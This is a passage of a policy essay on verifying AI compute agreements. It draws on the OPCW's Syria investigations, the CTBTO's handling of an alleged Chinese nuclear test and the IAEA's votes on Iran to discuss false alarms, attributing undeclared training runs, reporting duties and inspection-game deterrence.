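Catching more cheats hardly improves the share of alarms that are real violations, because most alarms come from honest parties. Reducing false alarms helps far more. A second check helps most, but only if its errors are independent of the first check's. If a faulty power meter caused the first alarm, another calculation from the same meter's readings will repeat the mistake.

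When deterrence works, few declarations are false, so each alarm is less likely to be real. If only one declaration in 200 were false, 8% of the first check's alarms would be real. Inspectors would then spend nearly all their time on honest developers, and the rare developer that cheated could expect them to blame its alarm on another malfunction.

### From alarm to report

The first four steps in the table come from Baker and colleagues. A fact-finding body's work ends with the published finding. The costs to the verification body are inferred.

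| Step | What inspectors do | Cost to the declaring party | Cost to the verification body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Ask questions | Some staff time | Gives a cheat warning |
| Focused investigation | Check the suspect site, staff or period more intensively | Disruption and more staff time | Fewer inspectors for other sites |
| Wider access | See more detailed test results, then possibly records and code | Risk to trade secrets | Blame for any leak |
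| Precautionary pause | Demand that some or all clusters shut down | Lost computing and delayed products | Lost credibility if the alarm was false |
| Published finding | Report the facts and their limits | Damage to reputation, even without blame | Exposure of its methods to attack |

Asking for clarification could resolve many false alarms, such as when a developer has read the counting rule differently. Baker and colleagues cite arms-control research that supports a standing commission of technical experts from all the parties. If its members meet regularly, one party can raise a discrepancy without making a formal accusation. Asking also gives a cheating developer a chance to delete its logs, so the body should already hold hashes of the relevant records or secure the records before it asks.

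A focused investigation uses the ordinary checks more intensively. Inspectors might sample more chips at one site or interview more of its staff. Nuclear inspectors often respond to an ambiguous result by measuring a plant's whole inventory again, which is slow and expensive. The equivalent for compute would be to recount every chip in a data centre and recalibrate its meters. Baker and colleagues think the expense is useful because it gives developers a reason to keep careful records.

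Wider access to the evidence puts secrets at risk. A test that released a few kilobytes of output instead of only a pass or fail could show inspectors where a mismatch lies, but it could also reveal an algorithm or a little training data. Baker and colleagues would also expand access to the evidence in stages, starting with the developer's own relevant employees. The verifier would read the developer's code only if the earlier stages failed.

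A precautionary pause stops violations on declared machines while inspectors work, but not on hidden ones. Baker and colleagues reserve it for extreme cases. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed, shutting down 100,000 chips for two weeks would cost about $67 million. Pausing after every alarm in the example would cost honest developers about $660 million a year, compared with about $33 million if the body waited for a second independent check. Waiting is therefore usually better, unless the suspected run is nearly complete and its result would be dangerous.

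### Syria: what happened, but not who did it

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission in Syria shows how a body can publish findings without naming a culprit. The OPCW's director-general announced the mission on 29 April 2014 under a general authority to uphold the chemical weapons treaty, and Syria accepted it. Its experts interview witnesses, examine munitions and send samples to several independent laboratories, but they are not allowed to say who was responsible. By April 2024, according to the OPCW, the mission had reported on 74 alleged attacks and concluded that chemical weapons had been used or likely used in 20 of them.

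The mission's standard of proof is *reasonable grounds*, which is met when a reliable body of evidence, consistent with other information, tends to show that an event happened. It is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The team that later named perpetrators used the same standard, and the OPCW (2023) describes it as the usual one for international fact-finding bodies.

The mission's best-known case was an attack in Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. Witnesses reported 43 deaths. Security problems kept the inspectors out until 21 April, by which time the bodies had been buried. At one building, Syrian officials said they had no authority to open locked flats. The OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission Regarding the Incident of Alleged Use* (2019) records these obstacles and states each conclusion with a different degree of confidence. The table pairs the report's conclusions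 with hypothetical ones about a developer that declared 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP while power records indicated 3 × 10²⁶.

| Confidence | Douma report | Possible compute report |
|---|---|---|
| Concluded | Objects at two sites had been in contact with reactive chlorine | The chips performed more operations than the developer declared |
| Reasonable grounds | Someone used a toxic chemical as a weapon | The extra operations were training |
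| Likely | The chemical was chlorine gas | The extra training produced part of the declared model |
| Possible | Two gas cylinders were the source | Chips listed as idle did the extra work |
| Unable to determine | Which chemical caused the victims' symptoms | Why the logs for those days are blank |

None of these statements names anyone, but some facts narrow the list of suspects. In Douma, the critical question was whether the gas cylinders had been dropped from the air, which would implicate the government's air force, or placed by hand, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack. The mission consulted experts in engineering, ballistics and metallurgy from three countries. In separate analyses, they found the damage consistent with cylinders striking the buildings with force.

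In May 2019, a website published a leaked assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, who judged it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand. The OPCW responded that the document touched on responsibility, which was outside the mission's mandate, and that it belonged with the team set up to identify perpetrators. *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled* argues that this reason is false and contradicts the OPCW's own reports. The objection about the mandate has merit because the mission had itself analysed how the cylinders landed, so that question can't have been outside its mandate when Henderson addressed it.

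The OPCW's weak reason does not make Henderson's conclusion right. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), Henderson was not a member of the mission and had not seen its witness interviews, laboratory results or expert studies. The same inquiry found that Henderson and a second inspector, Brendan Whelan, had broken confidentiality rules. An international labour tribunal later awarded Whelan €20,000 because the OPCW had not followed due process. The ruling did not concern the facts of the attack, according to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026), whose author has long opposed the critics.

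Syria read blame into the report as well. It called the inclusion of one witness's account of falling barrels or rockets a "disguised accusation" and complained that a paragraph about unexhumed bodies implicitly blamed the government. The OPCW (2019) replied that it had intended no blame and had based its conclusions on the combination and consistency of all the evidence. The ban on naming the culprit therefore did not protect the inspectors from political attack, and it was a poor reason to set aside an inconvenient document.

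A compute agreement could avoid part of this dispute if its mandate allowed inspectors to report any relevant fact, including those that narrow the list of suspects. Reports should also cover rejected explanations. *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* complains that the Douma report considered no explanation except a chemical attack. The mission did investigate one alternative, Syria's suspicion that a nearby warehouse and another facility had produced chemical weapons, and found no sign that they had. A list of every innocent explanation the inspectors had tested, with the results, would have made the complaint harder to sustain.

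Confidentiality made the Douma dispute worse. The OPCW published a 34-page interim report and held back parts of a draft of more than 100 pages for further analysis. Critics treated the missing pages as suppressed evidence. Compute inspectors will face the same suspicion because they will have to withhold trade secrets. They could let a small panel of experts from each party read the full file and publish any disagreement.

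### Two tremors in western China

The nuclear test-ban organisation faced a different problem in February 2026, when it had reliable measurements but no right to follow them up. On 6 February, a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He alleged that China had used *decoupling*, setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock waves. China called the accusation groundless.

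Robert Floyd, who heads the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), responded the same day that its monitoring network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. On 17 February, American officials released a time, a place and a magnitude of 2.75. Floyd then reported that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and it was "not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence" from this data alone (CTBTO, 2026).

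The statements are consistent, but the first could easily have been mistaken for an acquittal if Floyd had left out the 500-tonne limit. A report that inspectors "found no undeclared training" would be just as misleading if it left out the size of the smallest run they could have detected.

Other experts drew firmer or weaker conclusions from the tremors. *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* (Deccan Chronicle) reports that Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state who had also looked at additional data, saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a wave pattern that explosions can produce, but cautioned that earthquakes can look similar when only one good station records them. It could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang,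 2026) cites an estimate that decoupling in rock reduces the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-tonne test would then look like 8 to 15 tonnes, so the CTBTO's limit did not rule out the allegation.

An on-site inspection might have produced better evidence, but the test-ban treaty is not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of these ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed without a ratification in effect, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Both the accuser and the accused are therefore among the states holding the treaty back. Until it takes effect, the CTBTO cannot inspect a site or use the treaty's procedure for consultation and clarification. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira add in *Nuclear Testing* that the years since the alleged test make the matter harder to settle.

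The CTBTO had over 300 monitoring stations but could not take even the least demanding step in the escalation table. A compute agreement that installed sensors first and left the inspection rules for later would put its verification body in the same position. The parties could avoid this by applying the clarification and inspection rules provisionally from the day they sign.

The 500-tonne limit also depends on what records seismologists can compare a signal with. At known test sites, records of past explosions may allow them to recognise an underground test of a few tonnes, according to a 2020 study that Liang cites. The United States is collecting more such records. On 30 September 2026 it set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield tests (The Straits Times, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*).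 Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment imitated a decoupled test like those the United States accuses China of conducting.

### Telling a fault from a lie

Compute inspectors would need similar reference data, because they cannot tell from a failed check alone what caused it. Cankaya's overview separates three kinds of failure. In one, a record is missing or does not match its hash, and inspectors can report that the developer broke its duty to keep the record without deciding whether a disk failed or someone wiped it. In another, the checking machines disagree with one another, and the problem may be in the inspectors' own equipment.

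A discrepancy is difficult to explain when a record matches its hash but inspectors get a different result when they repeat the computation. The developer may have recorded the wrong settings, a machine may have malfunctioned, or the declared work may never have happened. Inspectors should first repeat the computation on other machines. If the mismatch disappears, their own equipment was probably at fault. If it remains, the original run or the developer's record of it differed from the declaration.

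Baker and colleagues list six reasons why honestly repeating a finished model's work might not give the same result. Five come from software and settings, such as random choices made on purpose, and developers can remove them by keeping full records and using consistent arithmetic. The sixth is hardware error, which is rare. In two studies they cite, random memory errors occurred at rates of up to about one and up to about thirty per billion hours of device operation.

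At that rate, a run as large as Llama 3.1's, with 30.84 million chip-hours, would have fewer than one such error on average. A developer could plausibly blame a random memory error for one failed check, but not for twenty. A defective chip could cause many failures, but they would all trace back to that chip, which the developer could hand over. This reasoning is weaker for training, where exact repetition is less well established.

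A developer that can always blame a malfunction is hard to deter. The audit calculation in which 3,200 random challenges had a 96% chance of exposing a developer with 0.1% false records assumed that honest records never fail. If 0.1% of honest records also fail, an honest developer would fail about 3.2 challenges a month and the cheating developer about 6.4, and the cheating developer could blame all of its failures on faults.

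The parties could agree on a *fault budget*, a number of failures above which an investigation starts automatically. With a monthly limit of nine, an honest developer would exceed it about once in 570 months, but the cheating developer would exceed it in only 11% of months. An annual limit works much better. Over a year, the honest developer would expect about 38 failures and the cheating developer about 77. If the limit were 57, the cheating developer would exceed it about 99% of the time and the honest developer about once in 500 years. Inspectors should therefore keep a running count of failures from month to month.

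This analysis depends on knowing the failure rate for honest developers. If it were actually 0.2%, the honest developer would be indistinguishable from the cheating one. Cankaya's overview therefore calls for tests to identify typical false alarms and their causes before an agreement relies on the system.

A monitoring program can flag honest work when its reference data are incomplete, as *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) shows. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current that a GPU (the type of chip most AI developers use) drew while idle, while training and while running a finished model. A program trained only on recordings of the permitted work, idling and running a finished model, flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, even when the training was disguised in one of five ways. But when Kimpson left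 the idle recordings out of the reference data, the program raised an alarm for 99.97% of honest idle time.

Kimpson also found that corrupt recordings can undermine the monitoring, so a developer should not supply the reference data alone. Both sides could record it together on randomly chosen chips, and repeat this for each new chip type and major software version. They should also stage faults and mock violations, as the American explosion did for decoupled tests, so that inspectors learn what a failing memory chip, a wrong software setting and a forged record look like.

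The parties would also need to agree on how the developer may claim that a malfunction caused the discrepancy. It should have to name a specific cause by a fixed deadline, before it sees the inspectors' evidence. If it blames a power meter, inspectors can test that meter, and if it blames a chip, it must hand over the chip. If the developer changes its explanation after each test, that is a useful fact for inspectors to report.

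Cankaya calls for a procedure that always attributes a mismatch to either error or malice. The Douma and CTBTO cases suggest that this is too ambitious, because evidence may be lost or too weak, and inspectors who had to choose would sometimes guess. The procedure should allow a third result, "unexplained", which counts against the fault budget so that a developer gains little by destroying evidence.

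Inspectors who rule out error in a false declaration will often come close to assigning blame, because they know who filed it. If they list every fault they tested and report that none accounts for the missing operations, most governments will conclude that the company lied. If the company blames someone else, inspectors may have evidence to test that claim, such as a record of which account deleted a log. A mandate limited to facts should allow them to publish that evidence.

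## Naming the violator when the verification body cannot

After inspectors publish the facts, someone else has to decide who was responsible and whether that party broke the agreement. Governments have given this job to special investigative teams and to a political board, and have sometimes done it themselves.

### Investigators with a mandate to name

In August 2015 the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW, to identify who had carried out the chemical attacks in Syria that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed. According to Masterson (2020), *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*, the team investigated six attacks and blamed four on the Syrian government and two on the Islamic State group.

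The team needed the Council to renew its mandate, and Russia, Syria's ally, could veto a renewal. Russia did so on 24 October 2017, two days before the team reported that Syria had used sarin at Khan Shaykhun. Further vetoes in November ended the team's work. Russia had voted to create the team and to renew it in 2016, after the team's first findings against Syria, so past support did not guarantee the next renewal.

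Britain then took the idea to the OPCW, where no member has a veto. In June 2018 a special session of member states voted by 82 to 24, more than the required two-thirds of votes cast, to have the organisation identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia pointed out that only 42% of the 193 members had supported the decision, as 46 attended without voting and 41 stayed away. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* suggests that many governments saw the issue as a quarrel between Russia and the West and did not want to take sides.

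Russia had proposed instead that member states set the mandate and choose the staff of missions such as the Fact-Finding Mission. In November Russia and China asked for a group of experts to consider whether the chemical weapons treaty allowed the OPCW to attribute responsibility. Members rejected the request by 82 votes to 30. The legal objection was weak, because the treaty requires inspectors to report information that might help to identify the origin of any chemical weapons used. A compute agreement could settle the question in advance with a similar clause about the origin of an undeclared training run.

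The Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. By January 2026 it had issued five reports on seven attacks, according to Defence24. It attributed six of the attacks to Syrian government forces and one, a mustard gas attack on the town of Marea, to Islamic State.

The team's first report, on three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017, relied partly on Syria's own declaration. The OPCW had kept samples of a sarin ingredient from Syria's declared stock, which contained phosphorus hexafluoride, an unusual impurity that came from Syria's production method. Remnants of a bomb from Ltamenah matched the samples closely. Syria had repeatedly insisted that its stockpile was always under its full control, which made theft by rebels an unlikely explanation (Arms Control Association, *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017*). In May 2026 Syria's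 mission to the OPCW announced that searchers had found 54 aerial bombs similar to those used at Ltamenah, and that the authorities had detained 18 people linked to the old programme. The new government has reasons to blame its predecessor, but the bombs are physical evidence supporting the team's conclusion.

The team establishes facts that link an act to a person, unit or government. According to its fifth report (OPCW, 2026), it cannot assign criminal responsibility or make final findings of non-compliance. The OPCW's member states and courts decide whether the act was unlawful and what should follow.

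The team also cannot compel anyone to provide evidence. Syria refused a visa to the team's first head and denied the team confidential information. The team's fifth report concerns a chlorine cylinder that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped on Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and had full access to the country for the first time because Assad had fallen. It published its conclusion more than nine years after the attack.

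### A political board: the IAEA and Iran

Nuclear inspectors report to the IAEA's Board of Governors, and the Board's 35 member states, rather than the inspectors, vote on whether a country is non-compliant. In 2025 the agency's director general reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites and had not credibly explained uranium particles that inspectors had found.

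On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board decided that Iran's failures to cooperate fully since 2019 constituted non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. In its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, but did not find that Iran was building a bomb. It did not need to decide which Iranian official or laboratory was at fault, because the safeguards agreement binds the state. It postponed deciding when to report to the Security Council.

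| Date | For–against–abstaining | What the Board decided | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Iran was in non-compliance | Iran announced a new enrichment site that day; Israel began bombing nuclear sites the next |
| 20 November 2025 | 19–3–12 | Iran must comply fully and account for its enriched uranium | Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections |
| 10 June 2026 | 21–3–10 | Iran must declare its remaining enriched uranium and admit inspectors | Inspectors still could not enter the bombed sites |
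| 9 September 2026 | 23–3–8 | The director general must report Iran to the Security Council | By mid-November inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant |

The sources for the votes are UN Geneva (2025), Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the IAEA (2026), and Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

The Board's first vote should not be blamed for the loss of access. Iran responded to it immediately by announcing the new enrichment site, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). The agency stopped its inspections when the Israeli strikes began. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. This chronology comes from the director general's report of November 2026, which the Iranian news site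 Tabnak published. Iran says the strikes have made safe access to the bombed sites impossible.

The November 2025 vote is clearer evidence. In September, Iran and the agency had agreed on procedures for restarting inspections, and Iran cancelled that agreement on the day the Board passed its resolution. Having a separate political organ make the finding therefore gave the inspectors little protection.

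The Board is also better at finding a breach than at getting a response. It took 15 months to refer its finding against Iran to the Security Council. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear work and then imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China, which can veto any Council action, joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis". Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Inspectors cannot say what has happened to about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

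For AI compute, the Board's main advantage is that no single state can block a finding. This advantage depends on having many members. In Daley's two-country agreement, the only voters would be the accuser and the accused, so any vote would end in a tie.

### Governments that name violators themselves

From 2009 a UN panel of experts monitored sanctions on North Korea and named ships, companies and officials that it believed had broken them. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members voted for it, and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April. By then it was examining reports that North Korea had shipped arms to Russia, so Russia was a subject of the panel's work and could also veto its mandate.

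Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN that October. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Russia cannot veto this team, but all its members are allies or close partners of the United States, and it has no UN mandate. Governments that distrust Washington can therefore dismiss its findings more easily than the panel's.

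A government acting alone has even more freedom to name violators, but less credibility with its rivals. On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the models that each company allegedly targeted, and describes how requests passed through cloud providers and resellers that removed information about the user. American developers had already made similar accusations. In February, according to Just Security, Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

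The agencies were much more confident about the companies' role than about the Chinese state's. They wrote that the campaigns had run "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than accusing Beijing of ordering them. According to CyberScoop, they also treated the scale of the activity as a sign that distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy. Scale is poor evidence of state direction, because six competing companies could adopt the same profitable technique without instructions. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a private act generally counts as the state's own if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, so awareness alone is not enough.

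China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and without legal basis. It described distillation as a normal, neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry disputed the rule but did not answer the specific claims about disguised accounts. It could dispute the rule because the two countries had never agreed on one. An agreement on compute declarations would remove that defence, but a government could still call the evidence against its companies false.

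Governments may also withhold a violator's name that they already know. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had not put any company on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, over distillation. In a separate case, the Treasury and several other departments had wanted for months to list Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that American officials suspect of diverting AI chips to China. President Trump said that the commerce secretary might have delayed the decision to avoid an escalation with China (UA.News, *US restricts Chinese firms' remote access to AI chips*). The Commerce Department listed Megaspeed and six affiliates in November (Tom's Hardware, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). A verification scheme that relied on governments to name violators would therefore get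 some names late or never, when those governments gave priority to trade or summit diplomacy.

### Whose training run was it?

In nuclear inspection the accused is nearly always a state, but a large AI training run can involve a data-centre operator in one country, a customer registered in another, a parent company in a third and perhaps a government behind any of them. Leading developers already work across borders. Moonshot, for example, usually releases a major model every six months, and expects this to take a year or more if it loses all access to computing outside China (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)).

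Suppose inspectors establish that a rented data centre was used for an undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The table gives evidence that would point to each possible culprit, and an innocent explanation that investigators would have to rule out.

| Possible culprit | Evidence against it | Possible innocent account |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | It altered logs or gave inspectors a false customer name | The customer disguised training as ordinary work |
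| Customer | Its account started the jobs and received the finished weights | Someone stole the account, or the customer had resold the capacity |
| Parent company | It paid for the run, supplied the data or now uses the model | A subsidiary acted without telling it |
| Government | Officials ordered or funded the run, or told the provider to stay silent | It had no staff or legal power to find out |

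Inspectors with access to the data centre could often collect evidence about the provider and the customer. They would mostly be unable to see payments, contracts and official orders, and intelligence services may hold the only proof of a government's role. A technical body could therefore name a customer's account long before anyone could prove that a state had directed the work.

Stored training transcripts might help as Syria's chemical samples did. If an undeclared model turned up, investigators could use the transcripts to test whether its weights descended from a model that a developer had declared. A match would not show who had continued the training, because someone could have stolen the weights. But the developer would have to either admit a theft or explain the model. The test would not help with a model trained from random starting weights, which would not descend from any declared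 model.

Splitting a run among several providers makes attribution harder. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 80 million chip-hours, which five providers could supply by each renting out 7,400 H100s for 90 days. Each would have hosted only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so if the threshold were 10²⁶, none of them would have seen a run that had to be declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this weakness in cloud records, where each provider holds data on its own customers and nobody adds up the totals.

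The paper also describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that providers track each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold. With a warning at 10%, all five providers in the example would raise one, but a customer who divided the run equally among eleven providers would stay just below the warning level at each. A central register could add up each customer's totals across providers, as long as it grouped customers by their ultimate owner and not by account name.

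Data centres that train one model together have to exchange results, so network taps at each site could also show investigators which ones were sending one another large, regular transfers. Investigators would naturally start with the customer accounts at both ends.

Someone independent of the provider would have to check the customer totals. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a system in which providers would compile their own logs, calculate each customer's FLOP and report twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security or accredited auditors. That would work against a deceitful customer, but not if the provider was helping the customer. A training run could also start and finish between two reports.

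American export rules avoid part of the problem by relying on ownership, so officials do not have to prove who ordered the work. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

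A compute agreement could similarly make each state responsible for training runs by companies headquartered on its territory. This would settle most cases involving subsidiaries, but it would also hold a government responsible for a company that had deceived it, and it would not cover a front company with no formal ownership link.

Making only the host state responsible would create a different gap. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and concluded that building a data centre locally does not guarantee control over it if a foreign company runs it. The operator may have to obey its home government as well as the host government. The agreement could keep the host state responsible for access and make the operator's home state responsible for the operator's records.

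### Would a duty to report settle it?

Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to decide who was at fault. A cloud provider or host government should usually notice a violation on its own machines or territory before an international verifier does. Its report would be evidence against the party it names, while a failure to report would suggest that the provider or government was complicit. Baker and colleagues include this in a short list of options, say it "could potentially" work, and do not develop it further.

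A 1949 ruling by the International Court of Justice supports part of the reasoning. In October 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. The court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had not warned the ships. Albania's silence counted against it only after the court had established that it must have known about the mines. To establish this, the judges relied on evidence that Albania watched the strait closely and on experts who tested what its lookouts could have seen. They also held that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that it knew what happened there.

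The same condition decides whether the proposal would work for compute. Suppose that 10% of providers that host a violation are complicit and never report it. The others are honest, and report it if they notice it before the inspectors do. The chance that a silent provider is complicit is then:

c ÷ (c + (1 − c) × (1 − d))

Here c is the share of complicit providers, and d is the chance that an honest provider notices the violation and reports it in time.

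| Chance that an honest provider reports in time | Chance that a silent provider is complicit |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

A provider's failure to report a violation is strong evidence against that provider only if honest providers almost never miss one. That may be true when a single customer rents 40,000 chips for months, but it is not true of the five-way split, where each provider saw only an ordinary customer. A verification body could measure how often honest providers miss violations by staging undeclared runs with cooperating customers and counting how many providers report them. Without such tests, accusing a provider that reported nothing would be mostly guesswork.

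Reports can mislead investigators too. A complicit provider that expected an inspection could report its customer first, and a government could blame a company that had followed its orders. If half of the complicit providers reported their customers, and honest ones reported 90% of the time, the chance that a silent provider was complicit would fall from 53% to 36%. Investigators should record when a report arrived and what prompted it, because a report made before anyone asked questions is much stronger evidence of a provider's innocence than one made on the morning of an inspection.

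The proposal is least useful against governments. If the provider and its host government both say nothing, investigators cannot tell whether the provider deceived the government or the government silenced the provider. A confidential channel to the verification body would help a provider that wanted to report, but the provider's staff would be taking a serious risk. When a developer owns its data centre, it is both provider and customer, so only the government is left to report. A hidden data centre may be unknown to everyone with a duty to report.

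There is also little existing law to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that, among the jurisdictions it covers, only the EU has a binding duty in force for AI model providers to report serious incidents. Requiring cloud providers to report their customers' training runs would go further, but it would be worthwhile because inspectors could establish a missed report from dates and logs. They could then record who had failed to report, even if they could not say who had been complicit.

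### Inside or outside the inspection body

The usual argument for keeping attribution away from inspectors is that they need the accused party's cooperation. Syria accepted the Fact-Finding Mission, which could not name violators, but refused to deal with the Investigation and Identification Team, which could. Naming violators also endangers an institution's survival. Russia ended both the Joint Investigative Mechanism and the North Korea panel, which had mandates to do so. Naming may also damage an inspection body's reputation for neutrality. After the Investigation and Identification Team's first report, Russia's foreign ministry called its authors "accomplices" in violations of the treaty's rules on investigation.

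These cases do not show that verification bodies would have been safer if they had not named violators. Critics attacked the Fact-Finding Mission's report on Douma although it blamed no one, and Russia's 2018 counter-proposal would have given governments control over such missions too. Iran withdrew cooperation from inspectors after other governments had voted. The OPCW has had an attribution team for more than seven years and has kept its other work. Its members approved the budget that included the team by 99 votes to 27. Both bodies that Russia closed also had mandates that needed regular renewal, which one state could block.

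There are practical reasons for the verification body to attribute violations itself. The investigators at Ltamenah could compare bomb fragments with the OPCW's own samples, and those at Kafr Zeita could examine a cylinder that the organisation had stored since 2017. An outside panel would have had to ask for access to both. If no international body names the violator, governments will do so anyway, using evidence that they may refuse to show. China's response to the distillation accusation suggests that this would do little to persuade the accused.

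The OPCW's present arrangement is therefore the best model for compute. Inspectors would establish what happened, a separate team in the same organisation would have full access to their files and name those responsible, and member states would decide whether to make a finding of non-compliance. The team should be set up before the first violation. The OPCW's team began work two years after the attacks at Ltamenah, and a similar delay would give the developer of an undeclared model time to use it, copy it and delete the logs.

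A treaty between only the United States and China would need a different safeguard, since no majority could outvote an objector. The two governments could write into the treaty a mandate for the team that lasts as long as the treaty does, fund the team in advance and choose its members from third countries. Neither could then end an investigation without withdrawing from the treaty. Either could still refuse to hand over evidence, as Syria did, and the team would then have to rely on chip records, satellite images and whatever other governments would share.

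## Working out whether a false declaration would pay

A developer considering a false declaration can estimate how likely inspectors are to notice, how likely anyone is to name it as the violator, and how likely governments are to respond. If the penalty it expects is smaller than the gain, it has an incentive to cheat. Mathematicians have modelled this choice since the early 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control and describes later uses in auditing and environmental monitoring.

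### Gain, detection and penalty

In the simplest version, a party cheats if the gain is larger than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. To deter it, the penalty must therefore satisfy:

penalty > gain ÷ chance of detection

With a 90% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 1.1 times the gain to deter a false declaration. In the test-ban example, the three inspections that Khrushchev would accept would have given a 6% chance of detection, so the penalty would have needed to be about 17 times the gain. The seven inspections that Washington wanted would have needed a penalty of about seven times the gain.

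The formula assumes that the violator keeps its gain after inspectors catch it. That is often realistic for compute, because a company that has copied a finished model can go on using it. If inspectors catch the run early enough to stop it, the violator loses the gain and pays the penalty as well. Cheating then pays only if:

(1 − chance of detection) × gain > chance of detection × penalty

At 90% detection, a penalty of 0.11 times the gain would now be enough, a tenth of the earlier figure. Catching a run before it finishes can therefore deter false declarations more effectively than a much larger fine afterwards.

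### A small inspection game

The formula treats the chance of detection as fixed, but inspectors choose when to visit and developers respond to what they expect. In 1962 Melvin Dresher of RAND analysed this as a game. In his game, inspectors have too few visits to cover the whole period, and the other side can count the visits as they happen. Michael Maschler extended the analysis in 1966 to cases where one side's loss does not equal the other's gain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) generalises both.

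The smallest case has two half-years and one visit. Suppose that the developer wants to hide one training run that fits within a half-year, that inspectors always find the run if they visit while it is under way, and that they can find nothing afterwards. Each cell of the table gives invented payoffs, with the developer's first and the inspectors' second.

| | Developer is honest in the first half | Developer cheats in the first half |
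|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit in the first half | 1, −1 | −2, −0.5 |
| Inspectors save the visit | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

If a hidden run succeeds, the developer gains 1 and the inspectors lose 1. If the inspectors catch a run, the developer loses 2 and the inspectors lose 0.5, because they would rather there had been no violation. In the top left cell, the inspectors have used their only visit, so the developer cheats safely in the second half. In the bottom left cell, the developer knows that a visit is coming and stays honest.

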